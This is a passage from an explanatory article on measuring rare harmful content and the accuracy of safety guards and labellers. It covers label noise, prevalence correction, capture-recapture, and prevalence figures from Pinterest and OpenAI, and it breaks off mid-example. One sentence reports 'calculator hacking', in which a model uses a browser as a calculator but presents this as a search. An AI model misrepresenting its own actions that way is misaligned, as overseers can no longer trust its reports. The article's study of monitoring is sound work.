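The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans for biopsy because of worrying symptoms, those patients were probably ill more often than the other 360, and the corrected recall is too low. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension for studies in which several screening tests determine who gets checked.

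Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on one or two patients. If only one of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had been ill, the corrected recall would be 87%, and if none had been, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%. In their simulations of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the definitive test, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 when the true value was 0.75.

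This problem is worse in AI conversation monitoring because the unflagged group is so large. Suppose reviewers check all 1,000 exchanges that a monitor flagged and find 500 harmful ones, then check a random 1,000 of the other 999,000. If they find no harmful exchanges in that sample, the monitor's estimated recall is 100%. If they find one, it represents 999 unflagged harmful exchanges, and the estimate drops to 33%.

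Some studies use different reference tests for people who screen positive and people who screen negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using the better test for those who screen positive inflates both recall and specificity. The MASAI trial followed up women who were not called back instead of examining them further, so it could have counted a slow-growing tumour that the screen missed as a healthy result.

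### Fraud that nobody has reported yet

Most fraud labels begin with a chargeback, a cardholder's request to reverse a payment. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that chargebacks typically come about a month after the payment, that cardholders overlook some fraud, and that some chargebacks are unrelated to fraud. A payment usually counts as legitimate until it is reported.

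*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay in fraud reports at Ant International, a payments company. It covers payments from April and May 2026 and the fraud reports that had arrived by late October.

| Days after the payment | Share of fraud reports received |
|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 90 | 93.9% |
| 120 | 98.3% |

A model trained on month-old payments would therefore learn that about a third of these frauds were legitimate. Waiting 90 days would correct most of those labels, but the model would then learn from three-month-old fraud. Some signals, such as card blocks, come sooner. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a system in which 30% of compromised cards were blocked within a day of the first fraud, and most within a week to ten days.

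Late reports also make a detector look less precise than it is. If 60% of its flags are correct but only 65.5% of the frauds it flagged have been reported, its measured precision is 39%. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a case in which flagged accounts were missing from the list of known fraudsters. The platform later banned many of them under new fraud cases.

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), late labels merely make a performance estimate out of date, as long as neither the delay nor the choice of cases to check depends on the model or the true label. Fraud teams usually can't meet that condition, because they mainly check alerts and otherwise rely on reports from customers, some of whom rarely read their statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out.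 If the bank blocks a payment automatically, no chargeback can follow, so the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

### Labelling by a written policy

Labels based on a written policy are open to dispute, even in benchmarks. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a substantial share of its guard model's apparent errors came from ambiguous or arguably wrong benchmark labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports harmful exchanges marked safe in one public dataset and factual, balanced answers marked unsafe in another. Some datasets have such errors because their labels rely on keywords, a problem that *Protect* (2025) describes in the public safety data its developers collected.

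People also tend to miss positives more often when they seldom see them, which is called the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) studies this effect on a platform where users label medical images. Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed blasts, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. The researchers varied how often blasts appeared among the images that came with feedback, and whether users gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability. They recommend adjusting the share of positives in the feedback, asking for probabilities, and recalibrating the answers before training a model on them. Harmful exchanges are far rarer than 20%, so people labelling them may need these corrections more.

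### Two annotators, 1,050 replies

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, the study that tried six training strategies on five guards, includes an audit of its labels. Two people read 1,050 prompt-response pairs, 150 from each of seven chat models, and judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.6% of pairs, but their kappa was only 0.66.

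Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two labelers would agree if each marked as many pairs harmful as before but picked them at random. Because both marked most pairs harmless, chance agreement was 78%. Their actual agreement of 92.6% is about two thirds of the way from 78% to 100%, so kappa is about two thirds. If each had marked half the pairs harmful, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 92.6% would have given a kappa of 0.85.

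The gap between raw agreement and kappa widens as positives become rarer. If two annotators each mark 1% of exchanges as harmful but never mark the same ones, they still agree on 98% of exchanges, even though their kappa is about zero.

The researchers also report an adjusted kappa of 0.85, which treats chance agreement as 50%. The lower kappa is more informative for training data, because the annotators disagreed mainly about the harmful class. The published counts imply that both annotators marked 93 pairs as harmful, the first alone marked another 68, and the second alone marked another 10. A calculator from Ausvet, an animal-health consultancy, reports agreement on positives and negatives separately. For these counts, when one annotator marked a pair as harmful, the other agreed 70% of the time, compared with 96% for pairs marked harmless.

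Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the language model that labelled the full corpus and its test set, marked 163 of the audited pairs as harmful. The agreement rates imply that the first annotator confirmed 138 of these and the second confirmed 94, so 15% or 42% of the model's harmful labels were wrong, depending on which annotator read the policy correctly. These percentages may not hold for the whole corpus, because the proportion of harmful pairs was about four times as high in the audit sample as in the corpus.

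A label that is correct for one task can also be wrong for another. Each prompt in the corpus came with a label from its original dataset, and these prompt labels matched the response labels in 50.5% of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs. Most mismatches were safe responses to "malicious" prompts. Some source datasets used "malicious" to mean a harmful request, while others used it to mean a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions. If a developer used the prompt labels to train a guard that judges responses, about 93% of the examples labeled harmful would be mislabeled.

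### Language models that flag too much, or too little

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small language models single sentences and asked whether each was harmful. For toxic comments, they instructed the models to answer "no" if unsure. They report that the models often flagged 60% to 70% of sentences when 10% to 40% were harmful, but the results varied a good deal.

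| Sentences | Truly harmful | Flagged by Llama 3 | Flagged by Qwen 2.5 | Flagged by Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 38% | 71% | 46% | 70% |
| Offensive tweets | 33% | 69% | 47% | 59% |
| Toxic comments | 11% | 37% | 22% | 37% |

The 60% to 70% therefore applies to Llama and Mistral on the two datasets where a third or more of the sentences were harmful. The toxic comments are closer to the problem of rare harm. Llama found 98% of them but also flagged about 30% of the other comments. At those rates, if 0.1% of comments were toxic, only about 0.3% of the comments Llama flagged would be toxic. All three models date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so current large models may do much better.

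Other models miss harm instead. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models failed to mark about 80% of the posts that people had judged hateful in a sample of Bengali social media. That figure is based on only 46 hateful posts, but it suggests that not every language model is overcautious.

A fairly high overall agreement rate can hide either problem. Automatic labels used to train *ShieldCLIP* (2026) matched a majority vote of three people on 86% of captions and 81% of images. Half of the captions and half of the images in the test sample were unsafe. If the labels were wrong equally often for safe and unsafe captions, the false positive rate would be 14%, and at 0.1% prevalence fewer than one in a hundred captions labeled unsafe would actually be unsafe.

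The errors also pass into the models that train on the labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares hate-speech classifiers trained on human labels with others trained on a language model's labels. The language model flagged too many comments about border control. For the classifiers trained on its labels, the topic's share of false alarms was four to five times its share of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for the human-trained classifier. Only about 11 test comments covered the topic, so leaving them out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004, and a developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the problem.

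Dobi and colleagues report that when experts at Pinterest checked a language model's false positives, the content was typically borderline and rarely plainly harmless. A detector trained on such labels would learn to flag some content that the written policy allows.

### Treating unreported cases as unknown

Positive-unlabelled learning is a method for data in which some positives have labels and every other case is unknown. This suits fraud, where a reported payment is usually fraudulent and an unreported one may be either. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. If c is the chance that a positive gets a label, then

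probability of being positive = probability of having a label ÷ c

The developer trains an ordinary classifier to predict which cases have labels, then divides its output by c. If customers report 40% of frauds (c = 0.4) and the classifier gives a payment a 2% chance of being reported, the chance of fraud is 5%. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the ranking, so a team that only investigates the highest-scoring payments doesn't need to know c.

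To estimate c, the share of positives that are labelled, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's scores over labelled positives held out of training. In their simulated example, this gave 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. But the proof requires that positives never resemble negatives. Suppose frauds look so ordinary that even a perfect model would give them an average fraud probability of 20%. If 40% of frauds are reported, their average score is 0.08, so the method estimates c as 0.08 instead of 0.4, and the corrected probabilities are five times too high.

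Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, had similar difficulty. They treat Greek energy firms without a confirmed fraud as unlabelled, because an audit may have missed fraud or never taken place. Their model starts with a prior estimate of the share of fraud that goes undetected. In a simulated example where the true share was 0.333, the data moved the average estimate only from 0.238 to 0.230, though the model still ranked the hidden frauds well. On the real data, the tax authority had already reinspected two of the six highest-ranked firms, and both had broken the rules.

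The assumption that labelled positives are a random sample of all positives is doubtful for fraud, since cardholders are more likely to notice a large theft than a small one. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* proposes a method that replaces this with a different assumption about how positives come to be labelled. User reports of AI conversations would be even more selective, because people may report an insulting reply but have no reason to report weapons instructions they asked for.

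### Correcting the loss

Positive-unlabelled learning can't handle false positives among the labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allow for errors in both directions. Let m be the labeller's miss rate and f its false positive rate. Let L₁ be the model's loss on an item if the item is harmful, and L₀ its loss if the item is harmless. The corrected losses are

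labelled harmful: [(1 − f) × L₁ − m × L₀] ÷ (1 − m − f)

labelled harmless: [(1 − m) × L₀ − f × L₁] ÷ (1 − m − f)

Averaged over the labelling errors, these loss estimates equal the loss that the true labels would have given. On one synthetic dataset, the methods were over 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels corrupted.

The correction assumes that every harmless item has the same chance of a wrong label, and likewise every harmful one. It also requires good estimates of m and f, although Natarajan and colleagues tuned them by cross-validation in their experiments. When harm is rare, a small mistake in f matters a great deal. A perfect learner trained with the corrected loss would give each item the probability

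(chance of a "harmful" label − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

Suppose the developer sets m to 10% and f to 1%, but the labeller actually marks 1.2% of harmless exchanges as harmful. The formula then gives every harmless exchange a probability of about 0.22%, more than twice a cut-off of 0.1%, so the detector flags everything. If the labeller actually marks 0.8% of harmless exchanges as harmful, the formula gives them a negative probability.

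Even with the right value of f, distinguishing a harmless exchange from one with a true risk of 0.1% takes a great deal of data. With the original labels, the harmless exchange has a 1% chance of being marked harmful, and the other has a 1.09% chance.

Hidden fraud breaks the assumption of equal error rates. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) argues that whether a company's fraud goes unnoticed depends on the company and the firms connected to it. A single miss rate for all fraud can't represent this variation.

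### Looking for the wrong labels

Another option is to train a model on part of the data and use it to find suspicious labels in the rest, as OpenAI did in its 2022 audits. *SafeLens* (2026) reports that removing training examples that had a harmful influence on the model, many of them apparently mislabelled, raised a video guard's accuracy from 73.9% to 76.7%.

Cross-validated relabelling assumes that a wrong label will disagree with the prediction of a model trained on the other labels. This works when errors are scattered. But if a labeller marks most questions about border control as hateful, the model learns the same rule and its predictions match the wrong labels. It may then flag a correct label on a comment about border control as an error.

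A second risk when harmful examples are rare is that deleting all suspicious examples would remove some of the most valuable ones. If the data contain only one example of some kind of harm, a model that has never seen that kind will probably score it near zero and disagree with its correct label. Protect's developers prevented this loss by keeping every item that the original datasets had marked unsafe. But when harm is rare, most of the wrong labels are likely to be among those items, so somebody has to check them. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can fail to correct errors or introduce new ones.

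### Two imperfect tests

Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate error rates without knowing anyone's true status. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, give the same two tests to people in two populations. Each population is divided into four shares: positive on both tests, positive on only the first, positive on only the second, and negative on both. The shares add up to one, so each population supplies three independent numbers, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: a miss rate and a false positive rate for each test, and a prevalence for each population. This is called a latent-class model because it treats true status as a class nobody observes.

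Hui and Walter compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the first group and 72% in the second, and a miss rate of 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. These miss rates were close to those found among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture, where Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine missed 3.3%.

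The method needs two populations with different prevalence. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the two tests must make their errors independently. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for their own two skin tests, although the culture results suggest it did little harm to the estimated miss rates.

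Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied tests whose errors are not independent. When two tests make the same mistakes, their agreement can make both look more accurate than they are.

### Labellers that share their mistakes

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, and estimates that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports stronger correlations between models that share a developer or architecture, and between models that are more accurate. Choosing the two most accurate labellers could therefore increase the correlation between their errors.

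As with two-stage guards, a second labeller helps less when it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose two labellers each have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and a developer keeps only the exchanges that both mark as harmful. At 0.1% prevalence, about 89% of the kept exchanges are harmful if the labellers' errors are independent, but only about 28% are if the errors have a correlation of 0.21.

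Using a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of one specialised decision model's confident errors. The instructions can also cause errors. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama and Gemma models labelled the same documents using the same codebook, and both did worst on the category "other". The researchers say this is consistent with a shared source of error. If the policy is ambiguous, every labeller that reads it may mislabel the same cases.

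Shared errors undermine Hui and Walter's method directly. The other remedies have trouble with language-model labels too:

- Elkan and Noto's method requires that positive labels be correct and that labelled positives be a random sample. Language models often flag harmless text, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that they recognise explicit abuse more consistently than implied abuse.
- Natarajan and colleagues' correction requires the same error rate for every harmless item, but the labels on border control show that the rate can depend on the topic.
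- Cross-validated relabelling requires that the checking model not make the labeller's mistakes. A checker trained on the labels may learn them, and a second language model may share them already.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. When harm is rare, people can also recheck every exchange labelled harmful, because almost all the errors are among them. In the example of a million exchanges, that means reading 10,890, or about 1%. If the reviewers also have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent of the first labeller's, the share of harmful labels that are correct rises from 8% to 89%.

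Real reviewers may be less accurate, because people can disagree about how to apply the policy. If the second annotator in the audit of 1,050 pairs was always right, the first had 90% recall and a false positive rate of about 7%. Reviewers with those rates would raise the share of correct labels to only 53%. The developer would then have to clarify the policy before more checking could help.

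## How can the true rate of harmful content be measured?

Developers can estimate the true rate of harmful content by labelling a random sample of all traffic and correcting for the labeller's mistakes. When harmful content is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the labeller's false positive rate, and overestimating that rate by a tenth of a percentage point can reduce the estimate to zero even when harmful content is present. Harmful content that the detector misses is harder to count, because reviewers have to look for it among exchanges that seem safe.

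### From flags to a rate

The number of flags depends on the detector as well as on how much content is harmful. When the guard with four possible thresholds scans a million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, it flags 50,940 at the loosest threshold and 600 at the strictest. Its flag rate ranges from 5.1% to 0.06%, while the true rate is 0.1% at every threshold. User reports are not a reliable measure of the true rate either. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence at Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

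If a labeller has recall r and false positive rate f, the share of cases it marks as harmful is

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose a labeller with 90% recall marks 0.5% of a random sample as harmful.

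| Labeller's false positive rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.22% |
| 0.4% | 0.11% |
| 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.6% | −0.11% |

Recall affects the estimate much less than the false positive rate does. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, lowering recall from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 0.11% to 0.13%.

The developer therefore needs to know f very precisely. If the labeller marks 40 of 10,000 known harmless exchanges as harmful, f could be anywhere from 0.29% to 0.54%, and the true rate anywhere from zero to 0.24%. Estimating the true rate to within 0.02 percentage points would take nearly half a million harmless exchanges, even if the developer knew the recall and the measured rate exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a 2025 paper on this correction, proposes a way to divide the known cases between harmful and harmless so that the interval for the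 true rate is as short as possible. In this example, nearly all of them should be harmless.

False positives also hide trends. If f stays at 0.4% while the measured rate rises by a fifth, from 0.5% to 0.6%, the true rate has doubled.

### Fifty positive tests in Santa Clara

Epidemiologists argued over this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tests (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for the test's errors and the make-up of the sample, they estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. That would have made the virus far less deadly than it appeared from confirmed cases.

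The estimate used a false positive rate of 0.5%, based on two false positives in 401 samples known to contain no antibodies. But that result is compatible with any rate from 0.06% to 1.8%. If the rate were 1.5%, false positives alone would explain all 50 positive tests.

Bendavid and colleagues later added more validation studies, bringing the total to 16 false positives in 3,324 samples. Pooling the studies gives a false positive rate between about 0.3% and 0.8%, which would leave the estimated infection rate clearly above zero. However, there were no false positives in one study's 1,102 samples and four in another's 150, so the rate among the people surveyed might not match the pooled average.

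Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the survey with a model that estimates prevalence together with the test's error rates, which can vary between studies. The resulting intervals were too wide to evaluate the claims about unreported infections. They add that statistical adjustment can't fully correct for people choosing to take part, and those who suspected they had been ill may have been keener to volunteer.

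A language model's false positive rate can vary between kinds of conversation, as the antibody test's did between groups of samples. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends the correction only when there are enough cases to measure the labeller's errors and those cases represent the target data.

### When the correction fails

Researchers who use language models as labellers often have too few known negatives. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to a model that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

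*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. Its automatic judge wrongly marked three of 94 dissimilar pairs of review comments as similar, a false positive rate of 3.2%, so any measured rate below 3.2% becomes zero. Such a zero means only that the judge can't distinguish the true rate from its own errors. The researchers handle the uncertainty better in their intervals, which they calculated by repeating each estimate 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's recall and specificity and a new sample of papers.

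A labeller with low recall causes the opposite problem, an estimate that is too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a language-model judge that finds only about a fifth of the defects in AI agents that carry out transactions. If such a judge flags defects in 10% of cases, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. That range is rough, because the researchers measured recall per type of defect and the correction needs recall per conversation turn. In one of their datasets the judge flagged nothing, so no correction can recover the true rate there.

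*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimator becomes unstable when r is not much larger than f, and describes an alternative called PPI++. People label a random sample, the language model labels both that sample and a much larger one, and then

true rate = people's rate + λ × (model's rate in the large sample − model's rate in the people's sample)

The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A poor labeller gets a λ near zero, which leaves the rate from people's labels almost unchanged, so the method doesn't depend on knowing f. But the method saves little work when harm is rare. For the labeller with 90% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate, it would add only about as much precision as having people label 22% more exchanges.

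### Pinterest's daily estimate

Dobi and colleagues' system at Pinterest estimates what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. A harmful post with a million views counts a million times, and one that nobody saw doesn't count. Each day the system takes five steps:

1. It lists every post that had at least one view, with its number of views and a risk score from Pinterest's safety models.
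2. It gives each post a weight based on views and risk, draws a random number U between 0 and 1, and calculates −ln(U) ÷ weight. It keeps the posts with the smallest results, which favours those with large weights. This takes a single pass through the data.
3. A language model reads each selected post alongside a policy description that experts have reviewed, and labels it.
4. The system divides each post's contribution by its probability of selection.
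5. It calculates a 95% confidence interval from the variation among the weighted labels.

The chance of selecting a post is proportional to views × (risk score + ε), where ε is a small constant. The views therefore cancel in step 4, and each selected post has a weight proportional to 1 ÷ (risk score + ε).

Suppose the sample contains 50 posts with a risk score of 0.9, of which 30 break the policy, and 50 with a score of 0.01, of which none do. With ε at 0.001, each high-scoring post has a weight of about 1.1 and each low-scoring post about 91. The estimate is 33 ÷ 4,601, or 0.7%, although 30% of the sample is harmful. If the language model marked one of the low-scoring posts as harmful, the estimate would rise to 2.7%. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day per policy, so a single label matters less than in this example, but Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that a few heavily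 weighted posts can still distort a daily figure.

The example also shows that sampling risky posts does not remove the problem of false positives. Wrong labels on safe-looking posts count the most in the estimate, so Pinterest would need to know the labeller's false positive rate across all views, which could be quite different from its rate on a set of difficult test cases.

Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan-Gladen correction as optional and leave it out of their main production figure. They prefer to keep the figure simple and monitor the labeller's error rates separately, by having people review some of each day's posts and by retesting the labeller on expert-labelled examples. The published interval therefore covers sampling error but not labelling error. They say that daily changes in many policy areas come less from sampling than from labelling decisions and shifts in topic, which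 a larger sample would not fix.

They report that weighting by risk as well as views raised the share of harmful posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, and that the system can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the average. They keep the actual prevalence, the names of the policy areas and the labeller's error rates confidential, so readers can't apply the correction themselves or tell how much true prevalence has changed when the measured rate changes by 5%. If four fifths of the measured rate were false positives, true prevalence would have to rise by about 25% to raise the measured rate by 5%.

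### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of a mental-health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
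| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs. The three rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI cautions that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures. In a footnote, it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. But it doesn't publish its detector's recall or false positive rate, or say whether it corrected for them.

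Depending on those rates, the true figure could be well above or below 0.15%. If the detector raised no false alarms but found only half of the users concerned, the true figure would be 0.3%. If it found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, the true figure would be about 0.06%. A false positive rate of 0.1% per user is easy to reach when each user sends many messages. For someone who sends 50 messages a week, one wrong flag per 50,000 messages is enough.

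OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, but gives no new rates. If the 0.15% rate still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's later figures measure its models' responses rather than the number of users in distress. In its simulation for GPT-5.6, the company forecast that forbidden mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model handles difficult conversations with users under 18, and warns against treating the results as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs.

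OpenAI checks its simulations against real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tests forecasts for several models using about 1.3 million past conversations. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking" and was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a search.

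This is a good test of the forecasts but not of the rates themselves, because the same automatic graders labelled both the simulated and real replies. The graders' false positives would inflate both figures, so the two would still match even though both were too high.

### Harm below the threshold

To find out how much harm a guard misses, reviewers have to sample exchanges that it didn't flag. Often they will find nothing, and the "rule of three" gives the highest rate compatible with that result. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no harm in n random exchanges is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

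upper limit = 3 ÷ n

Finding no harm in 10,000 exchanges therefore still allows a rate of 0.03%.

Suppose a guard scans a million exchanges and reviewers confirm that 950 of those it flagged are harmful. They then read a random 10,000 of the 989,000 unflagged exchanges and find no harmful ones. The guard might still have missed as many as 297 harmful exchanges, so its recall could be as low as 76%. If it had missed 50, there would be a 60% chance that the sample contained none of them.

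Reviewers can find more of the missed harm by dividing the unflagged exchanges into bands by score and sampling the high-scoring bands more heavily. With the same 10,000 labels, they might get these results:

| Score band | Exchanges | Labelled | Harmful | Estimated total | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12 | 36 | 58 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 27 | 127 |
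| Lowest | 900,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 675 |

The guard missed an estimated 63 harmful exchanges, for a recall of 94%. The reviewers also have 13 examples of exchanges it missed, which they can add to its training data. But they read fewer exchanges from the lowest band than a simple random sample would have included, so they know less about it. New kinds of harm are most likely to be in that band, and if it contained 675 harmful exchanges, recall would be only 56%.

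Labelling errors can do even more damage in the lowest band, because each exchange reviewed there represents 225 others. A reviewer who wrongly marked one harmless exchange in 1,000 as harmful would produce four false positives, which would add about 900 nonexistent missed cases to the estimate. Somebody should therefore recheck every positive from that band.

Random sampling can't reliably measure very rare harm. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are more likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling, as Pinterest does. This works only if something already known about a conversation predicts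 the failure.

### Two detectors and the harm that neither finds

Capture-recapture estimates missed cases from the overlap between two detectors. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Epidemiologists use it with two lists of patients to estimate how many patients are on neither. If the first detector finds n₁ harmful exchanges, the second finds n₂, and m are on both lists, then

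total harmful exchanges = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful exchanges, and one detector finds 600 of them while the other finds 500. If the detectors work independently, the second should find half of the first one's 600, so 300 are on both lists. The formula gives 600 × 500 ÷ 300 = 1,000, the true total. Together the detectors found 800 and both missed the other 200.

Two detectors of harmful text are unlikely to be independent, because both detect explicit threats more easily than disguised ones.

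| Correlation between detectors | On both lists | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Truly missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.21 | 351 | 854 | 105 | 251 |
| 0.41 | 400 | 750 | 50 | 300 |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between the errors of language-model judges. Even at that correlation, more than half of the missed harm would stay hidden. The detectors' combined coverage looks more complete when they share more blind spots.

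Some errors raise the estimate instead. If one detector specialises in English and the other in Chinese, few exchanges will be on both lists and the estimate will be too high. False alarms have the same effect unless both detectors raise the same ones. If a tenth of each detector's flags were false and none of these overlapped, the independent detectors in the example would give an estimate of about 1,235. Reviewers therefore need to confirm the flags before applying the formula.

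With three or more lists, epidemiologists can model some of the dependence between them, though they still need an assumption about the cases that no list contains. It helps if the lists come from different kinds of evidence, such as hospital records and death certificates. AI developers could compare a guard's flags with complaints from people harmed by users, but they often couldn't trace a complaint to a conversation.

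### Conversations that nobody may read

All of these methods require a person or a program to examine conversations that raised no suspicion. Privacy rules often prevent this. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and traffic from other companies' software. They also excluded conversations with file attachments because of technical limits.

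The excluded traffic may well have a different rate of harm. Someone planning a crime has good reason to choose a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing, while business users may be more careful than average. If the excluded traffic made up 40% of the total and had three times the rest's rate of harm, the true rate would be 1.8 times the estimate. A larger sample of the permitted conversations would not reduce this error.

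Removing personal details protects users but also limits what researchers can measure. Without account identifiers, they can't tell whether a hundred harmful messages came from one person or from a hundred. Deleting old conversations also limits measurement. A company that deletes them after 30 days can't go back to count older cases of a newly discovered kind of misuse, or relabel them under a revised policy.

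Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats, could take their place. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data. That is accurate enough to give outsiders a rough idea of common problems. But the people in WildChat agreed to have their chats published in return for free access, so anyone with something serious to hide would probably have declined.

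## What if the base rate changes or the adversary adapts?

If only the share of harmful exchanges changes, developers can correct a detector's probabilities with a simple formula, and they can estimate the new share without labels. The correction fails when harmful exchanges start to look different, and people who misuse AI have good reason to disguise them. Detecting such a change requires labelled examples of harmful exchanges, so when harm is rare, developers may have to label tens of thousands of exchanges to find enough.

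### Correcting for a new prevalence

Label shift is a change in prevalence while each class keeps the same internal distribution. If fraud doubles in December but fraudulent payments look the same as in November, a detector's recall and false positive rate don't change, but its precision rises and its predicted probabilities become too low. Concept drift here means a change in what the positives or negatives look like. If thieves switch from buying electronics to buying gift cards, recall may fall even if the fraud rate stays the same.

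As with undersampled data, the correction for label shift multiplies each case's odds by one number:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

The prior odds are prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence). If a guard is trained on data in which 3.6% of exchanges are harmful and used on traffic in which 0.1% are, the correction divides the odds implied by each score by about 37. A score of 50% becomes 2.6%, and a score of 90% becomes 19%.

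The developer needs to know the new prevalence, and often doesn't. In 2002 Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, published a way to estimate it from unlabelled cases:

1. Take the training prevalence as a first guess.
2. Correct every new score with the odds formula, using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a better guess.
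4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose 1% of a guard's training data was harmful, and the guard gives only two scores. It gives a high score to 80% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones, and a low score to the rest. If 5% of exchanges in the new traffic are harmful, then out of 10,000 exchanges, the guard gives a high score to 400 harmful ones and 95 harmless ones.

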